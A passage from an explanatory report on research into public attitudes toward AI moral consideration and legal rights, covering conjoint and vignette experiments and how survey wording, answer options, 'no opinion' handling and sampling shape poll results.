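With data for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like language on twelve outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A single session of reading articles about catastrophic risk did change some answers, making people less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The articles' content therefore mattered more than their style. According to Hou and colleagues, *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) likewise found no overall effect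 of human-like descriptions on trust in AI products.

None of the thirteen outcomes was about whether AI can feel or how people should treat it. The closest was how much responsibility people assigned to the AI system itself when something went wrong. The combined data favoured no effect on that outcome, but the result for language models alone was inconclusive. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of changing what the system is called. Both versions of the passage about thinking and decisions used the terms "large language models" and "AI", so people who read the plainer version still knew the article was about AI.

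## How the system is described: feelings, autonomy, body, behaviour

People cared more about a robotic puppy than about a Roomba, but the name, the picture and the description all differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. To measure the effect of one feature, researchers write the descriptions themselves and randomly assign each person a version to read.

In a *vignette* experiment, people read a short scenario describing the AI. One group might read about an AI that has feelings and another about the same AI without them, and then both groups answer the same questions. This works well for one or two features. But two versions of each of 11 features would produce 2,048 possible descriptions, too many for a survey to give each one its own group of readers.

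A *conjoint experiment* avoids this problem by varying many features at once. Participants see descriptions of two systems side by side, each with randomly drawn features, and pick one. The researchers then compare how often people chose descriptions that included a given feature with how often they chose descriptions that lacked it, whatever the other features were. The difference is the feature's average marginal component effect.

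In a hypothetical example, people compare 200 pairs of AI systems (400 descriptions in total) and say which system in each pair it would be worse to harm. The descriptions vary in only two features.

| | Has a body | No body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses emotions | chosen 65 times out of 100 | 55 out of 100 | 120 out of 200 (60%) |
| Doesn't express emotions | 45 out of 100 | 35 out of 100 | 80 out of 200 (40%) |

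Expressing emotions has an effect of 20 percentage points (60% − 40%), and having a body has an effect of 10 points (55% − 45%).

The subtraction is fair because random assignment gave both rows the same mix of systems with and without bodies. If 180 of the 200 emotional systems had bodies but only 20 of the unemotional ones did, then at the same four rates people would choose 64% of the emotional systems and 36% of the others. The gap would be 28 points, but 8 of those would be due to the bodies.

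An effect of 20 points is larger than it sounds. In about half of the pairs, both systems express emotions or neither does, so participants can't choose between them on that basis. For systems that express emotions to be chosen 60% of the time overall, they have to be chosen in about 70% of the pairs where only one system expresses emotions. But even a large effect doesn't show that anyone thinks harming these systems is wrong, because participants have to pick one from each pair.

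### Eleven features in one experiment

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) used this method with 1,163 US adults from Prolific. They took seven features from earlier research and added four that pretest participants had rated as especially important.

The participants read that most people think it very wrong to harm a child but not very wrong to harm a rock. They then compared pairs of "artificial beings", which the researchers defined much as AIMS defines robots/AIs, and chose the one that it would be "more morally wrong for you to harm". Each person made 13 choices between two descriptions, for a total of 30,238 descriptions across all participants. To keep the task manageable, each person saw only seven of the 11 features, so the estimate for each feature is based on about 19,000 descriptions.

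Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". The table shows how many percentage points each level added to the chance of being chosen, compared with "not at all" or, for the body feature, with having no body.

| Feature | Somewhat | To a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves on the basis of moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
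| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Physical body | 6.6 (robot-like) | 15.9 (human-like) |
| Tries to avoid being damaged | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program for deciding how to behave | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to achieve goals | starting point | 8.4 |

The eleventh feature was the being's purpose, and participants were most protective of social companions. Compared with a companion, a being was 8 points less likely to be chosen if it was the subject of scientific experiments, 10 points less likely if it worked for a business and 12 points less likely if it provided entertainment.

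All of these effects were statistically significant, with margins of error of about 2 points. Their order in the table is less certain, because the effects of moral judgment and emotion expression were too close to rank, as were those of emotion recognition, cooperation and a human-like body.

Intelligence ranks last only because it had no "not at all" level. A being without any intelligence could hardly recognise emotions or cooperate, so that level was left out. Raising intelligence from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" added 8.4 points, compared with 12.4 for moral judgment and 4.3 for language. By that measure, intelligence mattered about as much as cooperation.

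If the effects of the features simply add up, people would choose a being that acts on moral judgments to a great extent over one that doesn't do so at all in about 70% of pairings. For complexity, the weakest feature with a full scale, the figure would be about 58%.

The pretest suggests that people are not very good at predicting what will influence them. When they rated 24 features directly, language came fourth and emotion recognition eighth, but in the experiment emotion recognition had a clearly larger effect than language. Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents directly how much each of a list of capacities contributes to an entity deserving moral consideration. Such ratings are useful for learning what people believe their reasons are, but those beliefs may not match how they choose.

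### Why would good behaviour matter so much?

Ladak and colleagues point out that four of the top five features concern how an AI behaves towards people. These features, which they call prosocial, are moral judgment, cooperation, expressing emotions and recognising emotions. Earlier research had mostly explained moral concern by the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain or pleasure. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat to their resources, identity and even survival, and so extend concern to an AI only if it seems to mean well.

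This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how threatening the beings seemed. The effect of emotion expression fits the older explanation at least as well, since showing emotion is the most direct sign of having feelings, and an AI that expresses rage isn't being prosocial. The result for cooperation is better evidence for the new explanation. A cooperative machine isn't obviously more capable of suffering than an uncooperative one, yet cooperation had a larger effect than trying to avoid damage, even though avoiding damage at least hints at pain.

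Ladak and colleagues consider two explanations for the effect of a human-like body. The body may make people think the system has a mind, or people may favour whatever looks like them. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because the descriptions already contained other clues about a mind. But participants saw only seven features and may still have used the body to fill in what the descriptions left out.

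The word "harm" could also have favoured beings with bodies, since kicking a robot is easier to picture than deleting a program. To check this, the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices. Most gave reasons about the beings rather than particular actions, and almost half said they had chosen beings that seemed more human. Participants also understood harm broadly, including psychological harm. The sample is small, but the answers make this possible bias seem less serious.

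### An AI that feels and an AI that acts on its own

The conjoint experiment included autonomy but not sentience. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* tested both in four preregistered vignette experiments with 2,702 US adults from Prolific. All participants read about Corion, an assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. They also read seven statements about each capacity their experiment varied, and a short story about a cool breeze.

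- Experiment 1 (254 people) varied autonomy. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. The other Corion couldn't turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a new calculation.
- Experiment 2 (256 people) varied sentience. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and was happy for the rest of the day. The other Corion felt nothing.
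- Experiment 3 (741 people) combined the two, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The text labelled the statements as being about autonomy or sentience.
- Experiment 4 (1,451 people) repeated this without the labels, in case they had clashed with what people already took the words to mean.

In every version, Corion's boss then blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues could stop.

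Participants rated statements about how people should treat AIs, whether fairness applies to them, whether they may harm people, and whether to ban advanced AI. The statements were about robots and AIs in general, not Corion, so the experiments measured how much describing one system changes people's views of all of them.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions of the published test statistics, and "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant.

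| Experiment | Description | Moral treatment | Fairness | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | +0.44 | +0.33 | +0.28 | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| 2 | Sentient | +0.24 (n.s.) | +0.26 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | Autonomous | +0.22 | +0.14 (n.s.) | +0.24 | near 0 (n.s.) |
| 3 | Sentient | +0.41 | +0.26 | near 0 (n.s.) | −0.15 |
| 4 | Autonomous | +0.24 | +0.18 | +0.11 | near 0 (n.s.) |
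| 4 | Sentient | +0.28 | +0.24 | near 0 (n.s.) | near 0 (n.s.) |

Describing AIs as sentient or as autonomous made people more willing to give them moral consideration. The researchers conclude that sentience had the larger effect. Experiments 3 and 4 support this, although the two effects on moral treatment were close in experiment 4, the largest. A comparison of experiments 1 and 2 shows a larger effect for autonomy, but those two experiments had different participants and smaller samples.

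The researchers also combined all four experiments and found an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages are much larger than any effect in the table because they include measures of how much mind, sentience and autonomy people saw in Corion, so 0.90 is not the effect of sentience on moral concern.

In experiments 3 and 4, moral consideration was lowest when Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient. Either capacity alone raised it, but in the larger experiment an AI with both did not receive significantly more than an AI with just one.

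The two descriptions differed more clearly in how threatening they made AI seem. Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in experiment 2, where the text didn't specify whether Corion was autonomous. Participants apparently assumed that a sentient Corion was also more autonomous, because those who read about one rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. Once the researchers specified autonomy separately, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. ChatGPT's release before experiment 3 could also explain the change.

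This matters for any survey that describes an AI as "sentient" without saying more. In a pilot study for these experiments, participants associated sentience with free will and human-like intelligence as well as with pleasure and pain. So a respondent who opposes legal rights for a sentient AI may be picturing a machine that acts freely. People also infer sentience from autonomy. In experiment 1, reading that Corion was autonomous raised its rated sentience by about 30 points, even though the text attributed no feelings to it.

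Autonomy made AI seem more harmful but also increased moral consideration for it. In the conjoint experiment, too, people thought it worse to harm the more autonomous being. These results also complicate the idea that people give moral consideration only to AIs that don't threaten them. Perceived threat may still reduce concern, but evidently by less than autonomy otherwise increases it.

Describing an AI as sentient had no consistent effect on support for bans. It increased support in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no difference in the largest. Reading about one contented sentient AI doesn't reliably change people's minds about banning sentient AI.

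The experiments all compared an AI described as having a capacity with one described as lacking it. None had a group that read about Corion without any mention of autonomy or feelings. Some of the effect may therefore come from the denial, because reading that Corion "does not have moods or emotions" could lower concern below what it would be if the description didn't mention feelings.

### Earlier experiments on feelings

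People treat a robot with more consideration when they read that it has feelings, according to LMU Munich's announcement *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019). A team led by Sari Nijssen and Markus Paulus asked people whether they would put one individual (a human, a humanoid robot or an obviously mechanical robot) at risk to save a group of injured humans. People were less willing to sacrifice the robot after reading a story that humanised it, and many said they would let the injured people suffer instead.

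These stories changed several things at once. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), an account from Nijssen's university, lists thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions together. Paulus singled out feelings as especially important, but because the stories also gave the robot thoughts, they are weaker evidence about feelings than the Corion vignettes.

In another 2019 study, Lee and colleagues tested feeling and thinking separately. According to Ladak and colleagues' summary, people gave robots more moral standing when the description said they could feel, but saying they could think and reflect made no difference.

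The evidence on thinking has been less consistent since then. Lee, Lucas and Gratch, in *Comparing Mind Perception in Strategic Exchanges*, asked 202 people to divide 20 lottery tickets between themselves and a machine, then rate its moral standing. The average rating was 4.20 if the machine could feel and 3.65 if it couldn't. Thinking made about as much difference, with average ratings of 4.23 if the machine could think and 3.62 if it couldn't. But in a second study, people negotiated with a virtual robot for up to six minutes, and only the capacity to feel increased its moral standing.

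Each ticket was a chance of winning $10, so the offers are a rare measure of people's behaviour as well as their stated attitudes. When the machine could reject the offer and leave both sides with nothing, people offered an average of 10.3 tickets to a machine that could feel and 8.4 to one that couldn't. When the machine couldn't reject the offer, the averages were 7.0 and 5.3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A machine has no use for lottery winnings, so the extra tickets may reflect a habit of fairness more than concern for its welfare.

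### Can a survey just declare that an AI feels?

Telling participants that an AI is sentient assumes something many of them doubt. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, people gave low consciousness ratings even to imagined machines that nobody could tell from humans. If someone thinks a feeling computer is a contradiction in terms, it isn't clear what their answer about its rights would mean. Others may take the question as a hint that experts expect sentient AI, and adjust their beliefs to fit.

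Ladak and colleagues avoided the problem by describing only behaviour. They said that the beings "expressed" emotions, but not whether the beings felt them. Participants who believed that machines can have feelings could infer them, and the rest could respond to the behaviour alone. People did make this inference in the two experiments of *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, where participants saw more capacity for experience in a robot that simulated emotion.

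The drawback is that the answers then mix moral views with factual ones. Imagine two towns of 100 people, where a survey asks whether the law should protect a particular chatbot from mistreatment. In the first town, everyone would protect anything that can feel, but only 20 people think the chatbot can. In the second town, everyone thinks the chatbot can feel, but only 20 would protect it. In both towns, 20% answer yes. A question that begins "Suppose this chatbot could feel" would get 100% yes answers in the first town and 20% in the second.

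Defenders of conditional questions slightly overstate their case when they say that only such questions can separate what people believe about AI feelings from what they think a feeling AI would be owed. A survey can also ask people what they believe and what they would protect, then compare believers with doubters. But believers may like AI more in general, and the comparison can't show what someone who is certain that no machine can feel thinks a feeling machine would be owed. Finding that out requires asking them to suppose that one exists.

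It also matters whether people can imagine an AI as it is described. In experiment 2 of the Corion study, participants who read that Corion had feelings gave it an average sentience rating of 69 out of 100, compared with 6 among those who read that it had none. The corresponding averages for autonomy in experiment 1 were 75 and 12. Participants were only a little less willing to accept an AI that feels than one that acts independently. However, some may have just repeated what the text told them, and an average of 69 for a machine with "a wide spectrum and intensity of moods and emotions" suggests that some doubt remained.

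Questions that ask people to assume an AI is sentient would understate their moral commitments if they still doubt the assumption, since a sceptic may refuse rights to a "sentient AI" because they can't take its sentience seriously. These questions could also overstate those commitments, because it is easy for people to be generous to a being they never expect to meet.

Question wording can reduce the suggestion that sentient AI exists. Dreksler and colleagues used the word "assuming", which makes it plain that the AI's experience is hypothetical, while the AIMS phrase "sentient robots/AIs" includes the assumption without marking it as one. None of these researchers randomly assigned people to the two wordings, so the effect of the difference is unknown.

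Setting the question in the future may also make it easier for sceptics to imagine an AI that can feel. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, found that people credited future AIs with more emotional capacity than current ones, and valued them more as feeling entities. However, someone who accepts the idea of a feeling AI in 2050 may still reject it for ChatGPT.

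## Answer options, phrasing and information shown before the question

Two surveys that describe the same AI in the same way can still get different results if they differ in their answer options, how they phrase the proposal, or what they give people to read first. An experiment on AI rights tested phrasing and reading material by random assignment. The evidence on answer options is weaker because most of it comes from polls that also differ in other ways.

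In a Mechanical Turk study by Lima and colleagues, changing "AI programs" to "robots" made no detectable difference to people's answers on average. Changing the rest of the sentence did affect their answers, as did having them read for about a minute and a half beforehand.

### Eleven rights, before and after reading

Participants rated one statement about each of 11 rights, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), with 0 as neutral. They then read information cards and rated 11 statements again. The statements were about what the law should allow or forbid, and none included the premise that the system could feel.

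The table's last column shows how phrasing affected the first round of answers. The "indirect" versions made the AI the object of the sentence, and the "explicit" versions used the word "right".

| Right | Average before | Average after | Effect of phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | +0.17 | +0.21 | Explicit lowest |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 | Explicit lowest |
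| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 | Explicit highest |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 | Explicit lowest |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 | Indirect highest |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 | Explicit slightly highest |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 | Explicit slightly lowest |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 | Indirect higher than explicit |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 | Indirect highest |
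| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 | Indirect lowest |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 | Indirect highest |

(The paper prints the first average for contracts without its minus sign.)

Protection from cruelty was the only right with an average rating above zero, and even that was much closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "somewhat agree". The right to hold assets was the least popular. Lima and colleagues had included it partly because a robot with money could pay for the damage it caused, as a company can. The example statements they give don't mention this reason, so many participants may have thought of a robot being wealthy rather than being able to pay for damage.

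The sample was not typical of the country, as it leaned liberal and only about 3% of participants were in the oldest age group. Lima and colleagues repeated the study with 164 people recruited by the research firm Qualtrics to match the US population on gender, age and region. The rights ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.86 before the cards and 0.66 after), which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on who uses Mechanical Turk. The second study was too small to estimate the level of support precisely.

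### When the sentence contains the word "right"

For each right, the researchers randomly assigned people one of three phrasings. For payment, for example, the direct version was "Robots should receive payment for their work", and the explicit version was that robots "should have the right to be paid".

The word "right" had its largest effect on support for protection from cruelty. The version that used the word got at least 0.39 standard deviations less support than the other two, or about half a point on the scale. The average across all three versions was only 0.17, so the version with the word probably averaged slightly below zero. People may therefore have supported the one right they seemed to favour only when the statement didn't call it a right. Lima and colleagues suggest that people object to cruelty towards machines but don't think a legal right is a reasonable way to prevent it.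 People in other surveys who opposed legal rights but supported a law against mistreatment seem to have held a similar view.

The indirect version got more support than the explicit one for eight of the 11 rights. Lima and colleagues think the indirect version may give the impression of a new duty for people and companies rather than a new right for a machine.

That could be part of the explanation, but the indirect versions often differed in meaning as well. "Valid contracts can have robots as parties" uses "can" rather than "should", so a participant could read it as a claim about what is possible. "No one can coerce AI programs to complete any work" might seem true to someone who thinks that programs have no will. The indirect statement about lawsuits covered both suing robots and being sued by them "for injuries and damages", so anyone who wanted compensation after a robot accident had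 a reason to agree.

The right to life shows how much the content matters. Here the indirect version, "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots," was the least popular, even though it avoided the word "right". Support for it was at least 0.21 standard deviations lower than for the other phrasings. A "right to life" is abstract, but this sentence spells out that owners could not turn their robots off.

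For copyright, the explicit version got the most support, the opposite of the result for cruelty. This may be because "rights granted under copyright law" is a familiar phrase and people know that a company can hold such rights. The word "right" therefore doesn't lower support on every topic, so a pollster can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

Phrasing mattered less in the second round. For contracts, the advantage of the indirect version shrank from at least 0.46 standard deviations to at least 0.16, and the researchers report phrasing effects on four of the 11 rights, down from all 11 in the first round. People who have just thought about a subject may depend less on the exact words. They may also have remembered their first answer and repeated it, even when the second statement was phrased differently.

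### A minute and a half of information

Between the two rounds, each participant read one of four randomly assigned sets of six to nine cards about legal personhood. Reading took an average of 98 seconds. Anyone who failed a question about the content had to read the cards again, and the researchers excluded people who failed more than once.

| What the cards explained | People | Change in support, in standard deviations |
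|---|---|---|
| Some non-humans already have legal rights, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River | 306 | +0.44 |
| The law does not reserve personhood for humans | 296 | +0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what legal personhood requires | 286 | +0.14 |
| The law has denied rights to some humans, such as women, slaves and children | 382 | +0.13 |

The examples of companies and rivers were the most effective, especially for the rights to sue, enter contracts and hold assets. Companies have these rights, and the cards mentioned the first two explicitly. After reading them, participants who might have thought a contract with a machine was absurd knew that people sign contracts with non-humans every day.

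The cards corrected a belief about what legal rights are, which changed what participants understood the statements to mean. They contained no argument that AI deserves anything, so it would be a little misleading to call this persuasion. Without this explanation, many survey respondents will answer as if they had been asked whether a robot is a kind of human.

The cards had no significant effect on support for protection from cruelty. Lima and colleagues suggest that support had little room to rise, but it averaged 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2. A better explanation may be that the cards were about legal personhood, and people can object to cruelty without knowing, for example, that a company can sue.

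Even the most effective cards moved average support by only about 0.4 points, less than half the distance between one answer and the next. None of the ten unpopular rights had positive average support afterwards. Of the participants who opposed rights on average in the first round, 17% supported them on average in the second.

### Did asking twice change the answers?

Another problem, which Lima and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who see nearly the same questions twice, with some information in between, may change their answers because they guess that the researchers expect it. Every participant read one of the four sets of cards, so no group answered twice without reading anything relevant.

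The researchers think the bias was minimal, partly because participants spent long enough on the cards to take them in. They also argue that this kind of bias would have moved answers about different rights in different directions, whereas the changes were consistently positive. This second reason is weak because all four sets of cards leaned towards rights for AI, as the researchers more or less acknowledge, so anyone trying to please them would have moved in the same direction on every right.

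Comparing the groups gives a better defence, because everyone answered twice and repetition alone should have affected all four groups about equally. Support rose by 0.13 points among people who read about women, slaves and children, and by 0.41 points among those who read about companies and rivers, a difference too large to put down to chance. If the cards about women, slaves and children had no effect of their own, repetition could account for 0.13 points of the rise in the other group, leaving about 0.28 points for the cards about companies and rivers.

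Participants may still have answered to please the researchers, because cards about rivers with legal rights make it easier to guess which answer the researchers might like. Measuring this effect would require one group that read cards on an unrelated subject and another that saw the statements only once, after the cards. Lima and colleagues also recommend testing information against AI rights, such as the dangers of granting them.

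### A choice between a tool and a person

The June 2026 poll in which about one US voter in ten would make AI eligible for rights used a different kind of question. A *forced choice* makes respondents pick one of several opposed statements. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) presents the result, from a survey that the firm Noble Predictive Insights ran for the news service from 1 to 4 June with 2,585 respondents:

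- 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be treated as a tool that humans control.
- 11% thought that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.
- 12% were not sure.

The headline that Americans "reject legal rights" for AI is based on a choice between two statements that aren't opposites. Most respondents preferred the statement calling AI a tool to the one making it eligible for personhood. Someone who wants AI to stay under human control but have legal protection from cruelty, as animals do, has to choose one of these, and "tool" is probably closer to their view.

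Legal protection for AI systems was more popular than freedom from human control in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, so some people support the first but not the second. The Center Square's question had no answer option for this view.

The option in favour of rights was otherwise quite easy to agree with. It covered only advanced systems, set no date, and required only that they be eligible. Its exact scope is unclear because The Center Square paraphrases the question and describes the option as "legal rights or personhood" in one place and "legal rights and personhood" in another. Someone who would grant a few rights but not personhood could accept the first version and reject the second.

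Support for rights was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans and 12% among independents who lean towards neither party. This is surprising, because liberals were more favourable than conservatives in several other surveys, including Lima and colleagues' survey. The parties may really agree about personhood. Alternatively, liberals may be more likely to want modest protections, and a question that offers none would not show this difference.

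### A choice with something in the middle

The polling firm Verasight offered a compromise. According to Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025), respondents chose the statement closest to their view:

- 38% thought that some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations.
- 34% thought that no AI should have legal rights, whatever it can do.
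- 8% thought that advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans.
- 20% were not sure.

Some kind of right was favoured by 46%, four times the share in the Center Square poll. The middle option may well explain part of the difference. Suppose Verasight had removed it, and that of the 38 people in every 100 who chose it, 30 had switched to "no rights" and 8 to human-like rights. Opposition would have looked much stronger, with 64% against rights and 16% in favour, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

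But this support can't all be attributed to the middle option, because the figures come from 353 people who had used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support. They may feel more warmly towards AI than people who have never used a chatbot. They made up about 23% of the survey's 1,519 respondents, who were polled from 3 to 8 September 2025. If nobody else in the survey favoured any rights for AI, the share of the full sample in favour would have been about 11% (46% of 23%), the same as in the Center Square poll. Support among the public is surely higher than that, but there doesn't seem to be a figure for it, since Verasight apparently put the question only to this group.

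Readers can easily miss that only part of a survey's sample answered a question. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* (2025) reports that 47% of "Americans" think their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions, but that question had only 353 respondents. A reader who saw only the headline and the size of the full survey would assume that four times as many people had answered.

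With 353 respondents, the margin of error is 6.8 points on each figure, so the 4-point lead of limited rights over no rights could easily be due to chance.

A simple split ballot would show how much the middle option matters in questions about AI rights. Only half of the respondents would see the option of limited rights. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) used this design to test the effect of a senator's name. Half of its respondents read that "Senator Bernie Sanders" had proposed making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, but that gap is only about as large as the margin of error, so the name may not have mattered.

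### Why these polls can't be set against AIMS

Among AIMS respondents with an opinion, 38% would grant legal rights to sentient AIs. The same percentage chose limited rights in the Verasight poll, but this is a coincidence. The table shows what each question asked people to accept. It leaves out those who were not sure or had no opinion, to make the results more comparable.

| Survey | Can the AI feel? | How people answered | In favour of some legal rights |
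|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS main 2023 | Yes, by assumption | Agree or disagree | 38% |
| AIMS supplement 2023 | Not stated | Agree or disagree | 27% |
| Verasight, emotional-support users | Not stated | None, limited or human-like | 57% |
| The Center Square | Not stated | Tool, or rights and personhood | 12–13% |

The main AIMS survey asks what people would grant an AI that can feel. The two polls describe the AI only as "advanced", which refers to what it can do. So someone who is sure no machine will ever suffer can agree with the AIMS statement and choose "tool" in the Center Square poll without contradicting themselves.

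Conversely, a lawyer might want AI systems to have limited rights and obligations because that would make it easier to settle who pays for accidents, and so choose Verasight's middle option without thinking that AI has any feelings to protect. Martínez and Winter did ask people to assume that the AI could feel, and about a third counted some sentient AI as persons. That is three times the Center Square figure, but Martínez and Winter's respondents could answer that they leaned towards the idea, and they didn't have to reject anything else to do so.

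The AIMS supplement is the fairest comparison for the Center Square poll, since neither described the AI as able to feel. Support was still about twice as high in AIMS. The surveys ran three years apart with different samples, so it is unclear how much of this gap the format explains. The format seems likely to matter, though, because AIMS respondents could agree with legal rights for AI and also agree, on another item, that AIs should be subservient to humans, while Center Square respondents had to pick a single answer.

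### What happens to people with no opinion

Leaving out the "no opinion" answers, as Pauketat and colleagues do for AIMS, can raise a percentage considerably. Imagine that 100 people respond to a statement. If 60 agree, 25 disagree and 15 have no opinion, there are two ways to report the result:

- Of all 100 people, 60% agree.
- Of the 85 people with an opinion, 60 ÷ 85 = 71% agree.

Both figures are correct, but a newspaper could describe the first, 60% of all respondents, as "most people" and the second, 71% of those who gave an opinion, as "seven in ten". Multiplying the second figure by the share of respondents who gave an opinion gives the first: 71% × 0.85 = 60%.

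In 2021, an average of 17% of AIMS respondents chose "no opinion" on the items about how to treat sentient AIs. If that share applied to the statement about respect, the published 75% would be about 62% of all respondents, still a clear majority. But at the same rate, any published figure below about 60% would represent less than half of all respondents. For example, 57.5% supported welfare standards for sentient AIs in 2023, which would be about 48% of all respondents if 17% had no opinion on that item too.

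Leaving out people with no opinion also distorts comparisons between subjects. Suppose 60% of all respondents agree that animals deserve some protection, and 60% agree that AIs do. In AIMS, about 4% had no opinion about animals, compared with 17% for AIs. With those people excluded, the published figures would be 62.5% for animals and 72% for AIs, so AIs would appear about 10 points more popular despite equal support. AIMS actually found much more support for animals than for AIs, and the true gap is probably a bit larger than the published one.

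There is still a good case for leaving out people with no opinion. They haven't said no, and counting them in the total makes a confusing statement look unpopular. Publishing all three numbers is safest.

The percentage "of those with an opinion" is not a reliable forecast of what everyone would say if they had to choose. Verasight's *The Age of AI* (2025) reports that 50% of US adults agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI" in summer 2025 and 24% disagreed, which leaves about 26% who did neither. Of those who took a side, 68% agreed. In June 2026, Verasight asked about the same statement without offering a neutral answer, and 60% agreed. If feelings about AI hadn't changed between the surveys, about 10 of every 26 people who had taken neither side would have agreed and 16 would have disagreed, so they would have leaned the opposite way from the people who already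 had a view. Feelings may have changed, though, because the surveys were almost a year apart.

When a survey offers an easy way to decline a question, many people may take it. The June 2026 survey also asked whom people trusted more to decide whether an AI model was safe. The US government got 30%, the AI company Anthropic got 14%, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Legal personhood for AI is at least as unfamiliar. The 12% who were "not sure" in the Center Square poll seems low by comparison, and some of the 77% who picked "tool" may have done so because it sounded sensible, without thinking about the alternative.

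### The pull towards agreement

Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. They may want to be polite or finish quickly, or they may assume that a statement in a survey is probably reasonable. This tendency inflates support for the statement in any agree-disagree item.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 people agree with any statement they are shown, and the other 80 are evenly divided about legal rights for AI. Then 60% will agree that "AI should have legal rights" (20 + 40), and 60% will also agree that "AI should not have legal rights." A reader who saw only one of these results would think the public leaned that way.

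Researchers could detect this problem by putting the statement to half of the sample and its opposite to the other half. If the percentages who agree with each add up to much more than 100, people are agreeing too easily. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues came close to such a test with two contradictory statements about the timing of safeguards, and majorities agreed with both.

A forced choice avoids respondents' tendency to agree, because it doesn't give them a single statement to agree with. This could be another reason support for AI rights was lower in the Center Square poll than in AIMS, where agreeing with the statement about legal rights always meant favouring the AI. AIMS did not include a reversed version of the statement, so the size of this effect is unknown.

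The same tendency to agree makes the results of the experiment on 11 rights more convincing. Judging by the published examples, agreeing also meant favouring the AI in that experiment, and people still rejected ten of the rights. If some respondents were agreeing out of habit, the real opposition was stronger than the averages suggest.

### Animals, nature or robots

A *bundled question* asks about several things at once and allows only one answer. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) is based on a good example. The firm asked 1,000 US adults how far they agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". In total, 68% agreed, 20% were neutral and 12% disagreed. (The page dates the survey to 11 May 2026, while Verasight's *2026 SPSP Omnibus Survey Report* (2026), which has the same question and nearly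 identical results, gives 11 to 16 March.)

We can learn almost nothing about attitudes toward robots from this result. People who have owned a dog have a reason to agree, whatever they think of machines. Others may have thought that animals feel and robots don't, and chosen "neutral" or "somewhat agree" as a compromise.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 10 think that animals, nature and robots all have feelings, 20 think that only animals and nature do, 60 think that only animals do, and 10 think that none of them do. If people agree whenever at least one of the examples fits, 90% will agree. If they agree only when all three fit, 10% will. In both cases, 10% believe that robots have feelings. We can't tell from the survey which way people read the question, and they probably didn't all read it the same way.

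The headline keeps the word "or", but a reader interested in AI will notice the robots. Surveys that asked about AI alone suggest that far fewer than seven in ten Americans think robots can feel. In the main AIMS survey of late 2024, 17% thought that at least one existing robot or AI was sentient.

Questions designed specifically for AI can have the same fault in a milder form. The right "to sue and be sued" combines a power with a liability, so someone who thinks people should be able to sue a robot after an accident, but that the robot should not be able to sue them, has no accurate answer. "Be respected and treated the same as other people", from the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, combines an easy demand (respect) with a hard one (equal treatment). In the Center Square poll, one option combined being a tool with being under human control, and the other combined rights with personhood.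 Each of these would need to be split into at least two questions to show which part people accepted or rejected.

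## Who is asked: panels, groups and countries

Two surveys with identical questions can get different answers because they reach different people. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to two samples of US adults. One was the usual AIMS sample, with 1,099 people from Ipsos and its partner panels. The other had 1,510 people from Prolific, recruited with the platform's "Representative Sample" option. The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items.

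That is far more than chance would produce, but it doesn't show how large the differences were, because with this many respondents even a gap of about 4 percentage points is statistically significant. Support for a ban on sentient AI differed by 9 points, at 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% on Prolific.

The table shows six indices that combine related items. The last column is an approximate conversion of the published test statistics.

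| Index | Ipsos mean | Prolific mean | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for various kinds of AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.45 |
| Mind perception in current AIs (0–100) | 45.6 | 40.6 | 0.22 |
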